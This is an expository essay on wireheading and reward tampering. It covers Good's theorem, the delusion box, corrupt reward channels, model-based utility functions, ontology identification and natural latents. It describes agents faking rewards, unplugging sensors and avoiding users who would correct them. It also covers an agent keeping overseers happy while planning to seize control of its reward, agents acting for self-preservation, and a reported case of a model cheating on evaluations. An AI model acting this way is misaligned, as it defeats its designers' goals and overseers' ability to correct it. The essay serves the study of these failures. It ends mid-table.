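value of deciding now = max over a of [ sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e) ]

value of looking first = sum over e of P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ]

An agent that checks its sensor before deciding can pick the best act for each reading, instead of one act for all the readings it might receive. It could still choose the same act every time, so on average it can't do worse by looking first. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends this result to evidence that shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a blurred dial.

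According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, the proof assumes that looking is free and does not affect any event that determines how well the agent's acts turn out. It also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Schwarz gives an example of how easily such conditions fail. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could read a plot summary first for free, but it would spoil the novel.

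Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance fixes the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, although the true position is odd. The same happens at every position, so a glance always makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" seem more likely. Someone who can bet 60 cents to win a dollar on either answer would buy neither bet without looking, but would buy the losing one after a glance. The argument depends on the observer not knowing exactly what the glance has ruled out, since anyone who knew that only 52, 53 and 54 remained could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can leave an observer unsure of what it rules out. The valve agent avoids the problem because it knows whether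 its reading is "alarm" or "no alarm".

### Paying to silence an alarm

An agent could instead receive no penalty for leaks but a penalty of 100 for every alarm that nobody clears, with a repair clearing an alarm at a penalty of 20. With the sensor working, the alarm sounds at 32% of checks and this agent repairs the valve each time, for an average penalty of 6.4 per check. With the sensor unplugged, it receives no penalty. It should therefore be willing to accept a penalty of up to 6.4 per check to silence the alarm that the other agent would accept a penalty of up to 12.1 to have.

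As long as neither agent can reach the sensor's plug, both repair the valve after an alarm and leave it alone otherwise, so the owner couldn't tell which agent they had hired even from a long record of good repairs. Once the alarm-minimising agent unplugs the sensor, it stops making repairs, and the owner's average loss rises from 7.9 to 30 per check.

Good's theorem doesn't rule out unplugging the sensor, because it assumes that the decision to observe doesn't change the event the agent's payoff depends on. Here that event is the alarm, and unplugging the sensor changes it. The agent also hasn't made a reasoning error, since it can know that the valve is probably leaking and still have no reason to fix it.

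### The delusion box

An agent can control its readings crudely by unplugging a sensor. Ring and Orseau (2011) asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what very capable agents would do if they could write their own readings. They based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. Such an agent considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but a lack of intelligence can't explain any failure it has.

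Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which they call the inner environment. The box runs a program on each observation the inner environment produces, and the agent receives the output. At each step the agent chooses both an action in the inner environment and the box's program. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged, and the inner environment has no access to information about which program is running. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence as likely as their argument requires.

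They consider four agents, which differ in what they maximise.

**The reinforcement-learning agent** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much as possible. It can program the box to make every reward 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth more than P × 1 per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Honest work is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, a bound that generously allows a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

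P > P × r + 1 − P

which rearranges to P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work yields 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it yields 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so an agent that is already doing well needs to be more certain of the box before it gives up honest work. These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent may give up honest work at a lower P. If it expected honest work to yield 0.5 whether or not there was a box, any P above 0.5 would be enough.

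The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, which it judges from its observations alone. Each step of delay halves this value. The agent can program the box to show it the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Suppose that series takes three steps and actually achieving the goal takes ten. Faking success is then worth more than P/2³, and actually achieving the goal is worth less than 1/2¹⁰. The agent will therefore fake success whenever P exceeds 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%.

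The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, it makes many errors before it learns how that world works. It needs fewer errors to become convinced that it is in some world with a box that can change its observations, because those worlds together are more probable than any one of them. It then programs the box to produce an easily predicted sequence and makes no more mistakes. This is an extreme version of the problem with an agent that keeps whichever sensor surprises it least.

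**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and the box doesn't help it do this. The agent chose the box's program itself, so it would receive the same made-up sequence in any environment that contains a box, and it can't use that sequence to rule any of them out. To learn which environment it is in, the agent needs the observations that the box would replace.

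Only the knowledge-seeking agent stays out of the box, because it can't learn about the world from readings it has made up itself. The other three agents want a high reward, the appearance of success or an easy prediction, and each can get what it wants by making up its readings.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent is also fairly weak. They argue only that an idealised version, which plans with full knowledge of its environment, won't use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

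The paper's conclusion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence is harder to accept. Such an agent would have no reason to repair a leaking valve, and it might open a working one to find out what happens. It avoids the box because the box can't satisfy its goal, but that doesn't make the goal useful.

An agent that has retreated into a delusion box may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent can always give itself a reward of 1 as long as it remains the same agent, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can fake the reward and still receive accurate information about the world, which lets it detect threats in advance. For the goal-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau suggest that getting to safety might involve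 hiding, negotiating or eliminating the threat.

### When the reward itself may be wrong

The delusion box assumes that the agent has complete control over its readings, but an agent can also come across a false reward by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

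Their model is a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, in which each state s has a true reward, written Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers intended. The agent never receives this number. It receives an observed reward

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where Cₛ is the corruption function for that state. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. In a state with an honest sensor, C changes nothing. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than it would have if it had known the environment from the start.

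If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot reads a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and spends a fraction x of its time in the shower. If the readings are right, it loses 1 − x per step compared with the best possible behavior. If they are swapped, it loses x. One of these losses is always at least a half, and the robot cannot tell from its readings which case it is in.

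The "no free lunch" theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* generalises this. The paper's longer version proves it by pairing each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the readings stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Its losses in the two environments add up to the largest possible loss, so at least one of them must be half that or more. The same symmetry prevented an agent with three sensors from finding out whether they were all usually right or all usually wrong.

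Everitt and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent can fail almost as badly as possible even when it makes the sensible assumption that only a few states are corrupt. The agent tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence of it. The result holds even in an easy environment with no traps and plenty of good states.

Suppose there are eight rooms, at most two of which have corrupt rewards, and the robot can learn a room's reward only by entering it. After visiting them all, it works out which reading is the best sign of a high true reward and settles in the room that gives it. But that room may be corrupt, and going back to it just produces the same reading. In the worst case, the robot loses seven eighths of the maximum reward at every step, forever. The Bayesian agent still does as well as possible on average if its prior is right, but designers have reason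 to worry about the worst case because an optimising agent will seek out a false maximum reward.

Each room provides the only evidence about its own reward. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Decoupled feedback makes a difference even with only two rooms, at most one of them corrupt. With ordinary feedback, readings of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower leave three possibilities: both readings are right, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1. With decoupled feedback, the robot can ask about both rooms from each room. If it gets the same two answers in both, they must be right, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

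Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can get from any state to any other. In general, it can then learn every true reward if it can ask about each state either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the answers are correct, as with the corrupted sensors in the previous section.

Careful human evaluations given in a trusted laboratory can meet this condition. So can stories about what people value, if the agent can hear them in many places. Learning by watching a person act is less secure, because the person's behaviour mostly provides evidence about nearby states. All of this assumes that an answer's reliability depends on where the agent receives it. That assumption fails if, for example, a supervisor is wrong about showers and gives the same wrong answer in every room.

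If the agent can't cross-check its rewards, it can avoid pursuing the highest reading too single-mindedly. A "quantilising" agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. This works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, and the agent can stay wherever it likes, the average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with several good squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0:

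| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with more random choices (softmax) | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Someone who had only the observed rewards would have rated the first and last agents equally. The quantilising agent's true reward varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.32), presumably because it sometimes picked the corrupt square.

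Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume instead that true rewards change gradually between neighbouring states, so a corrupt reward stands out as a spike. Their algorithm marks the worst outliers as corrupt and replaces them with cautious estimates based on the neighbouring states. In two five-by-five grids, it learned the best route, with a true reward of 64 compared with 48 for an agent that trusted the readings. It needed about twice as much training as an agent given the true rewards. An agent that could raise the reward smoothly over a whole region would leave no spike to detect.

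### Tampering with the reward and with its inputs

A corrupt-reward process doesn't distinguish between different ways of getting a false reward. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues describe, a trained agent scored highly by going round in circles and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. It stayed within the rules of the game, whereas an agent that hijacks its reward channel interferes with the scoring itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) restricts the term "reward tampering" to inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes gaming a badly chosen score.

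Current AI systems sometimes raise their scores without doing the task as intended. In June, METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. On that basis, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The results support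 the theory's starting point that a capable system's score can differ from its success at the task. They are much weaker evidence about the delusion box or the theorems on corrupt rewards, which describe idealised agents maximising a known quantity. The figures don't show what the model was aiming for, and exploiting a loophole may be gaming rather than tampering.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Suppose a program subtracts 100 from the water agent's reward whenever the program receives an uncleared alarm. The agent could tamper with the function by rewriting the program so that alarms carry no penalty, or tamper with the input by unplugging the sensor so that the program never receives an alarm. The delusion box is an example of input tampering.

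Causal influence diagrams can help determine when an agent has an incentive to influence a variable. They are causal graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and the rewards it is trying to maximise. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to influence the variable, however capable it becomes. Even with a path, the agent may have no incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

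A standard agent's actions can change its future reward function, and through it the agent's future rewards. One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Rewriting that function would then gain the agent nothing, because the current version would still count every uncleared alarm in the plan.

This leaves the question of how the agent should treat changes that other people make to its reward function. If it expects a new function to change its future behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one, even against its owner. It has no reason to cause or prevent a change if it plans as though it would always act on the present function. A small grid world shows the difference. The agent should collect diamonds there, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. It can visit a user who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change it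 directly.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, then collects both |
| Uses its present function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or alter the function itself, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The third agent does what its designers wanted, but wouldn't protect its reward function from an accident. The guarantee also requires that nobody else reacts to the function itself. For example, if other agents could inspect the function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

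Another approach is to have the agent maximise the reward function that its user intends, and treat the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid world, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it has reason to gather more, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force. The designers also have to supply a sensor model for the user, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn how the corrections depend on it. Corrections that the agent can influence are particularly hard to model. A third design avoids this problem by using the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. That agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

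None of these methods prevents input tampering, because a correct reward function can still receive false inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the lens clear so it can find its way, but not if the reward function uses a separate camera.

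A reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions and readings could solve the problem in principle. It could give reward only for the exact sequence of actions that collects the diamond. But a designer who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it, so the method is useful only if the function can distinguish success from failure in histories that the designer didn't foresee.

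The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of on its latest reading. If the water agent unplugs the alarm, the silence that follows has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent's probability of a leak stays at 30%. If its penalty for leaks depended on that probability, the agent would gain nothing from the silence and would again value the working alarm at 12.1. This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to corrupt the model that produces them. Some of the agent's readings must also reveal whether it has done the task, because its beliefs can't reflect information it never received.

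## Stating a goal about events instead of readings

An agent that wants the alarm silent and an agent that wants the valve repaired can have the same sensors and beliefs, but the first has a goal about a reading and the second has a goal about an event. Soares (2015) argues in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that most goals cannot be stated in terms of what an agent observes. He imagines an agent whose input is a video stream and whose reward is above zero only when the video shows smiling human faces. If the agent is very good at getting reward, it will probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

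A happy crowd and a good photograph of one can produce the same video. A rule that scores only the video must give both the same score, so it can't express a preference for the crowd. Whether the agent ends up with the crowd or the photograph then depends on which is easier to arrange. The same holds for any two situations that produce the same sensor readings.

People could penalise the agent whenever they catch it reaching for the camera, and this might work for a while. But Soares expects that once a sufficiently capable agent works out that people control its reward, it will keep them happy while it looks for a way to take control of the reward permanently.

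### Sensors that are expensive to fool

Adding more and better sensors may not make an agent pursue the real goal. According to Soares, an agent rewarded for its readings pursues that goal only if achieving it is the easiest way to get those readings. Otherwise the agent does better with a Potemkin village, a sham that produces the right readings with as little effort as possible.

This condition is harder to meet than it may seem. The agent that was penalised for uncleared alarms incurred an average cost of 6.4 per check for honest repairs, or 64,000 over 10,000 checks. Permanently faking silence would be the better plan if it cost anything less than that, even though a single repair costs only 20. To prevent this, the fake has to cost more than all the honest work the agent expects to do from then on. Extra sensors raise the cost of faking only up to a point, because their readings all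 reach the agent through some common input, and the agent can take over that input instead of fooling each sensor.

The designer also has to estimate how hard it would be to fake a reading by a method nobody has thought of yet. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

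Expensive sensors may still be good enough for an agent with few abilities or a short job. The argument also doesn't apply to a score based on the agent's belief that the valve is tight, even though that belief depends only on the agent's sensor readings and actions. But computing that score requires a sensor model and a model of how valves leak. The designer has to state the goal about the valve first and derive the score from it.

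### What else a goal can be about

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Besides readings and the outside world, it can depend on the agent's internal states or on its actions. For the water agent, these goals allow different shortcuts:

| The goal depends on | Example | What would satisfy it while the valve leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | No alarms arrive | An unplugged sensor |
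| Internal states | The agent is confident that the valve is tight | An edited memory |
| Actions | The agent sends a crew after every alarm | A crew that mends nothing |
| The environment | The valve is tight | Nothing |

Many goals are mixtures. Someone may care about how things turn out in the world and also refuse to lie, which is a preference about actions. A goal can also concern the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it knows, rather than any particular action. Behaviour alone is usually not enough to tell which kind of goal an agent has, as with the two water agents before either could reach the sensor's plug.

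The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse because an agent can only judge the valve by its own beliefs. An agent that wants to believe the valve is tight will accept a false belief. If it instead wants the valve to be tight, it uses its present beliefs to predict what each plan would do to the valve, and it can predict that editing its memory won't stop the leak.

### Learning the model, then evaluating it

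Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this idea into a formula with two steps. First, the agent learns a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It chooses the most probable model:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here q is a program that simulates a world with chance events, P(h | q) is the probability of the history if that program is right, and ρ(q) is the program's prior, which is higher for shorter programs. Call the chosen model q₀. In the second step, the agent evaluates it:

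u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q₀) × U(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and U(h, z) measures how desirable that history is. If U is 1 when the valve is tight and 0 when it leaks, then u(h) is the probability that the valve is tight.

The agent can't expect to raise its probability that the goal has been met by interfering with its sensors. Suppose the valve has a 30% chance of leaking. If the alarm is connected, it has a 32% chance of sounding, in which case a leak is 89% likely, and a 68% chance of staying silent, in which case a leak is 2.2% likely. The average is 0.32 × 0.89 + 0.68 × 0.022, or about 30%, the same as with the alarm unplugged. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the agent's possible future probabilities always equals its present one, so the agent can expect a better probability only if it acts on the valve itself. The alarm is still worth having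 because the agent can use it to decide when to make a repair.

Hibbard demonstrates this with a tiny world of three yes/no variables, which normally run through a repeating pattern of seven steps. At each step there is a 1% chance of an upset. The agent observes two of the variables, and its goal is to match the third. It can also overwrite both readings with any values, which gives it a simple delusion box. The agent can work out the third variable exactly from the real readings, because that variable repeats the value one of the visible ones had a step earlier. It therefore leaves the readings alone, since overwriting them would force it to guess from the pattern, and its guesses would get worse as upsets accumulated.

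Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a world without chance events, an agent that had already learned the model would place no extra value on further observations. Such an agent would gain nothing from faking its readings, but it would have no reason to protect them either.

The agent starts without a model, so the designer can't write the goal in the model's terms. In the example, the goal refers to whichever environment variable the agent doesn't observe, and the agent has to find the matching part of its learned model. For a real agent, Hibbard suggests using names, descriptions, pictures or recordings to identify what the goal refers to, for example when the goal is for a particular John Smith to be healthy. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. If the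 designer knows nothing about the environment, they can't write a goal of this kind.

### When the model is wrong

An agent with a model-based goal still acts on its own estimate of the world, so any error in the model becomes an error in what the agent pursues. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

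This reply works well when the error shows up in the readings. Pistols and hair dryers behave differently, and an agent that survives its mistake can learn to tell them apart. But some errors leave the agent's predictions accurate, as when the tank's level sensor slipped on its bracket. An agent with a goal about the water level would then hold the tank at the wrong level indefinitely, and no other failure would reveal the error.

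Choosing between plans makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all actually worth 0, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will appear worth about 2.5. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favors overestimates, and the overestimate tends to grow as the agent compares more plans. A Bayesian agent with the right prior would discount its estimates to allow for this, but an agent with a wrong model may not discount them enough.

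A goal about the world can still be open to tampering, because the sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion. For example, "the alarm box is silent" is a statement about the environment, and an agent can make it true by unplugging the box. Hibbard's approach works only if the designer defines the goal in terms of the right part of the world.

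### A goal the agent can be wrong about

The designer may also describe the goal incorrectly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed external reference semantics, in which the agent treats the description of its goal as its current hypothesis about something outside itself, which he calls "Friendliness".

Treating goals as guesses is meant to make an agent accept corrections. An agent that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist changes to them, like the grid-world agent that avoided the user. If an agent regards its goals as guesses, it can take a programmer's decision to delete one as evidence that the guess was wrong.

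Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways an agent might understand its goal. It could try to satisfy whatever description its memory holds under the label "goal", but then it could replace that description with one that is easier to satisfy. It could aim at the current description, which removes the incentive to replace it but gives the agent a reason to resist corrections. Or it could aim at what the description approximates and treat corrections as information about it.

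The agent gets this information through a "Bayesian sensory binding", which is a sensor model with the programmer as the sensor. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent considers whether some action is Friendly and expects the programmer to respond with these probabilities:

| The action is | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
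| Not Friendly | 1% | 90% | 9% |

If the agent starts out 90% sure that the action is Friendly, approval raises this to 99.86% and an objection lowers it to 0.1%. Silence raises it to 95.24%, because the programmer is more likely to comment on something bad. The agent also has to allow for errors in the description when it judges a plan. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky gives the plan an 81% chance of achieving the real goal. This assumes that a plan can succeed only by fitting a correct description.

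Attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough to get these benefits. Yudkowsky warns that the goals will turn into proxies for whatever events can adjust the probabilities unless the designer is very careful.

Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that is unsure which of two goals is its real one. It assigns probability 2/3 to the true goal, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both. The agent can also set its own reward signal. If it loses and sets the signal to 1, only the perverse goal fits the evidence, so the agent becomes certain of that goal and values the loss at 1, which makes it prefer losing.

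Judged by the agent's original beliefs, the loss is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3. The agent mistakenly treats a signal it has set itself as honest evidence. To fix this, Everitt and Hutter propose ruling out any action after which the agent would expect reward signals different from those its beliefs about the goal imply. An agent with this restriction tries to win. In their 20-state simulation, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always faked the maximum reward. The restricted agent accurately inferred the probabilities of the possible goals, and under most settings its permitted actions led only to states with honest signals. These results cover only a single action followed by a single reward.

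A more direct solution would be to give the agent a correct model of how each state of its sensors distorts the signal. The agent would then disregard faked rewards. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem, but they fear the model would be too hard to specify in most settings.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) addresses another shortcut, in which an agent that learns its goal from people's values corrupts those values. Hibbard's later utility function evaluates outcomes at one time by the values of people at a different time, so the agent doesn't improve its score by changing people's minds.

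### Why a diamond has no address

All these proposals require the agent to find the valve, the programmer or John Smith in its model. Researchers call this ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things from which a model is built. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the standard example, an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal was chosen because it seems easy to define. Soares scores such an agent by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms and adding up the count over time.

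Suppose the agent resembles AIXI, the ideal agent from the delusion-box argument, and considers every program that could predict its readings. The designer knows what such a program's output means, because the output has to match the data from the agent's webcam. The rest of the program can be in any format. It may well contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms. In Arbital's most extreme case, the program simulates a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count real diamonds, the designer's code would then have to find the concept of diamond in the thoughts of simulated beings. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because the agent could again put a photograph in front of the camera.

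The designer could limit the agent to models made of atoms and always represent carbon by the number 6. The agent could then find diamonds in any of its models by counting the 6s bound to four other 6s.

### When the physics changes

A goal stated in terms of physical events can fail if the physics is wrong. Suppose an agent built to make diamonds can only model the world using the atomic physics of 1900. It would eventually see the results of quantum experiments, but it could not conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its models allows for that. The simplest explanation left would be that a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation. Its actions would be hard to predict, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its designer wanted.

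de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. The agent has replaced its model with a better one, and its goal may no longer be well defined. A person would probably decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along and carry on. De Blanc looks for a procedure that would do the same automatically.

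His method translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by the old states it corresponds to. To find a good translation, a program also constructs one in the opposite direction and checks how well each model can stand in for the other. It translates a state, predicts the result of an action in the other model, translates the result back and measures the mismatch. It also measures the mismatch in predicted readings, and looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

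In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs was:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
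| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as it should. Other goals would not carry over as well. If it had wanted to stand in the second square, it would now give full value to the second square and about half value to the third, which is the middle square. The agent could not resolve that half value by looking, because no fact about the corridor determines which old square the middle one corresponds to.

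de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also compares models by the readings and changes they predict, so it can't match up features that make no difference to either.

Some cases require a decision about values. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and an agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. The agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still find them in its new model of the world.

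These problems can come up long before an agent makes any discoveries in physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond well before it revised its theory of matter. One suggestion on Arbital is to limit the agent to models with a readable structure, such as causal graphs. The designer could then search the model for something that fits a description of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

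A commenter on Arbital argues that the difficulty comes from the diamond example, which makes it tempting to write the goal directly in the model's terms. According to the commenter, an agent that has learned from experience what "diamond" refers to can use the same method to work out what the word refers to under its new physics. This is a fair criticism of hand-coded atoms, but the method would have to learn what "diamond" refers to from readings alone, and it could learn that the word refers to the pictures instead of the diamonds.

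### When two models share a variable

The same difficulty arises between a person and a machine even if neither changes its model. John Wentworth calls it the pointers problem. What people want usually depends on latent variables in their own models, such as a friend's happiness or the health of a river. To give such a goal to an agent, they have to point to the corresponding variable in the agent's model, and there may not be one, even if the agent predicts accurately. Ay and Löhr showed that an agent can predict its readings perfectly with the wrong mechanism.

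Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to propose a condition under which two models must share a variable. The temperature shared by two chunks of gas is one example of a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that in each model the two parts are independent once the model's latent variable is known. If either part alone is enough to determine Alice's variable, then her variable is a natural latent and, by the earlier result, a function of Bob's.

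Conversely, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ provides no further information about it. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well.

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each batch. Unless the coin is close to fair, the two batches nearly always have the same majority. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's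 bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

A guarantee of this size is of little use for rare events. If a valve is leaking at 1% of checks, the total uncertainty about a leak is 0.081 bits, so a bound of 0.12 bits would hold even if Bob's model contained no information about the leak. A designer who cares about a rare disaster needs a much tighter bound.

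The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, but the function may be very hard to find or compute. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a similar objection to the telephone theorem. The assumptions are also demanding. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, and their predictions about those parts must match. An agent that has just revised its physics meets the second requirement only where its old theory already predicted correctly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents in such areas to ensure that their concepts carry over into later theories.

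Tampering can also destroy a natural latent. A lasting leak qualified almost perfectly with two batches of a hundred readings each. Suppose that someone may have unplugged the sensor, which would keep the alarm from ever sounding. Either batch still shows whether the alarm sounds at about 95% of checks, at about 5% or not at all. If it never sounds, neither batch shows whether the valve leaks, and the theorem no longer guarantees that Bob's model contains the leak. Alice would need separate traces of the leak that don't pass through the sensor, such as wet ground on both sides of the valve, and Bob's model would have to make the same predictions about those traces as hers.

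If such traces exist, Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents, a task Wentworth and Lorell leave to them.

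## Teaching a goal through labels that are themselves readings

People teach machines a concept by labeling thousands of cases, much as Alice could show Bob what she means by a word by pointing at examples. The machine looks for a concept that sorts the cases as people did. But each label reaches the machine as another reading, produced by a chain of causes, and the machine may learn a concept that refers to a different link in that chain than people meant.

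### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes an AI that should put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person puts objects on the pedestal, and a second person, the user, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The button press is the label, and it comes at the end of a chain:

strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → user sees it → user believes it is a strawberry → user presses the button

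The designers mean the third link. Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples. In 20 of them a plastic fruit fools the user, and in another 10 she presses the button by accident when there is no strawberry. Three concepts the machine might learn then fit the labels like this:

| Concept | Labels it gets wrong | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 20 plastic fruits, 10 slips | 97% |
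| The user believes there is a strawberry | 10 slips | 99% |
| The button goes down | None | 100% |

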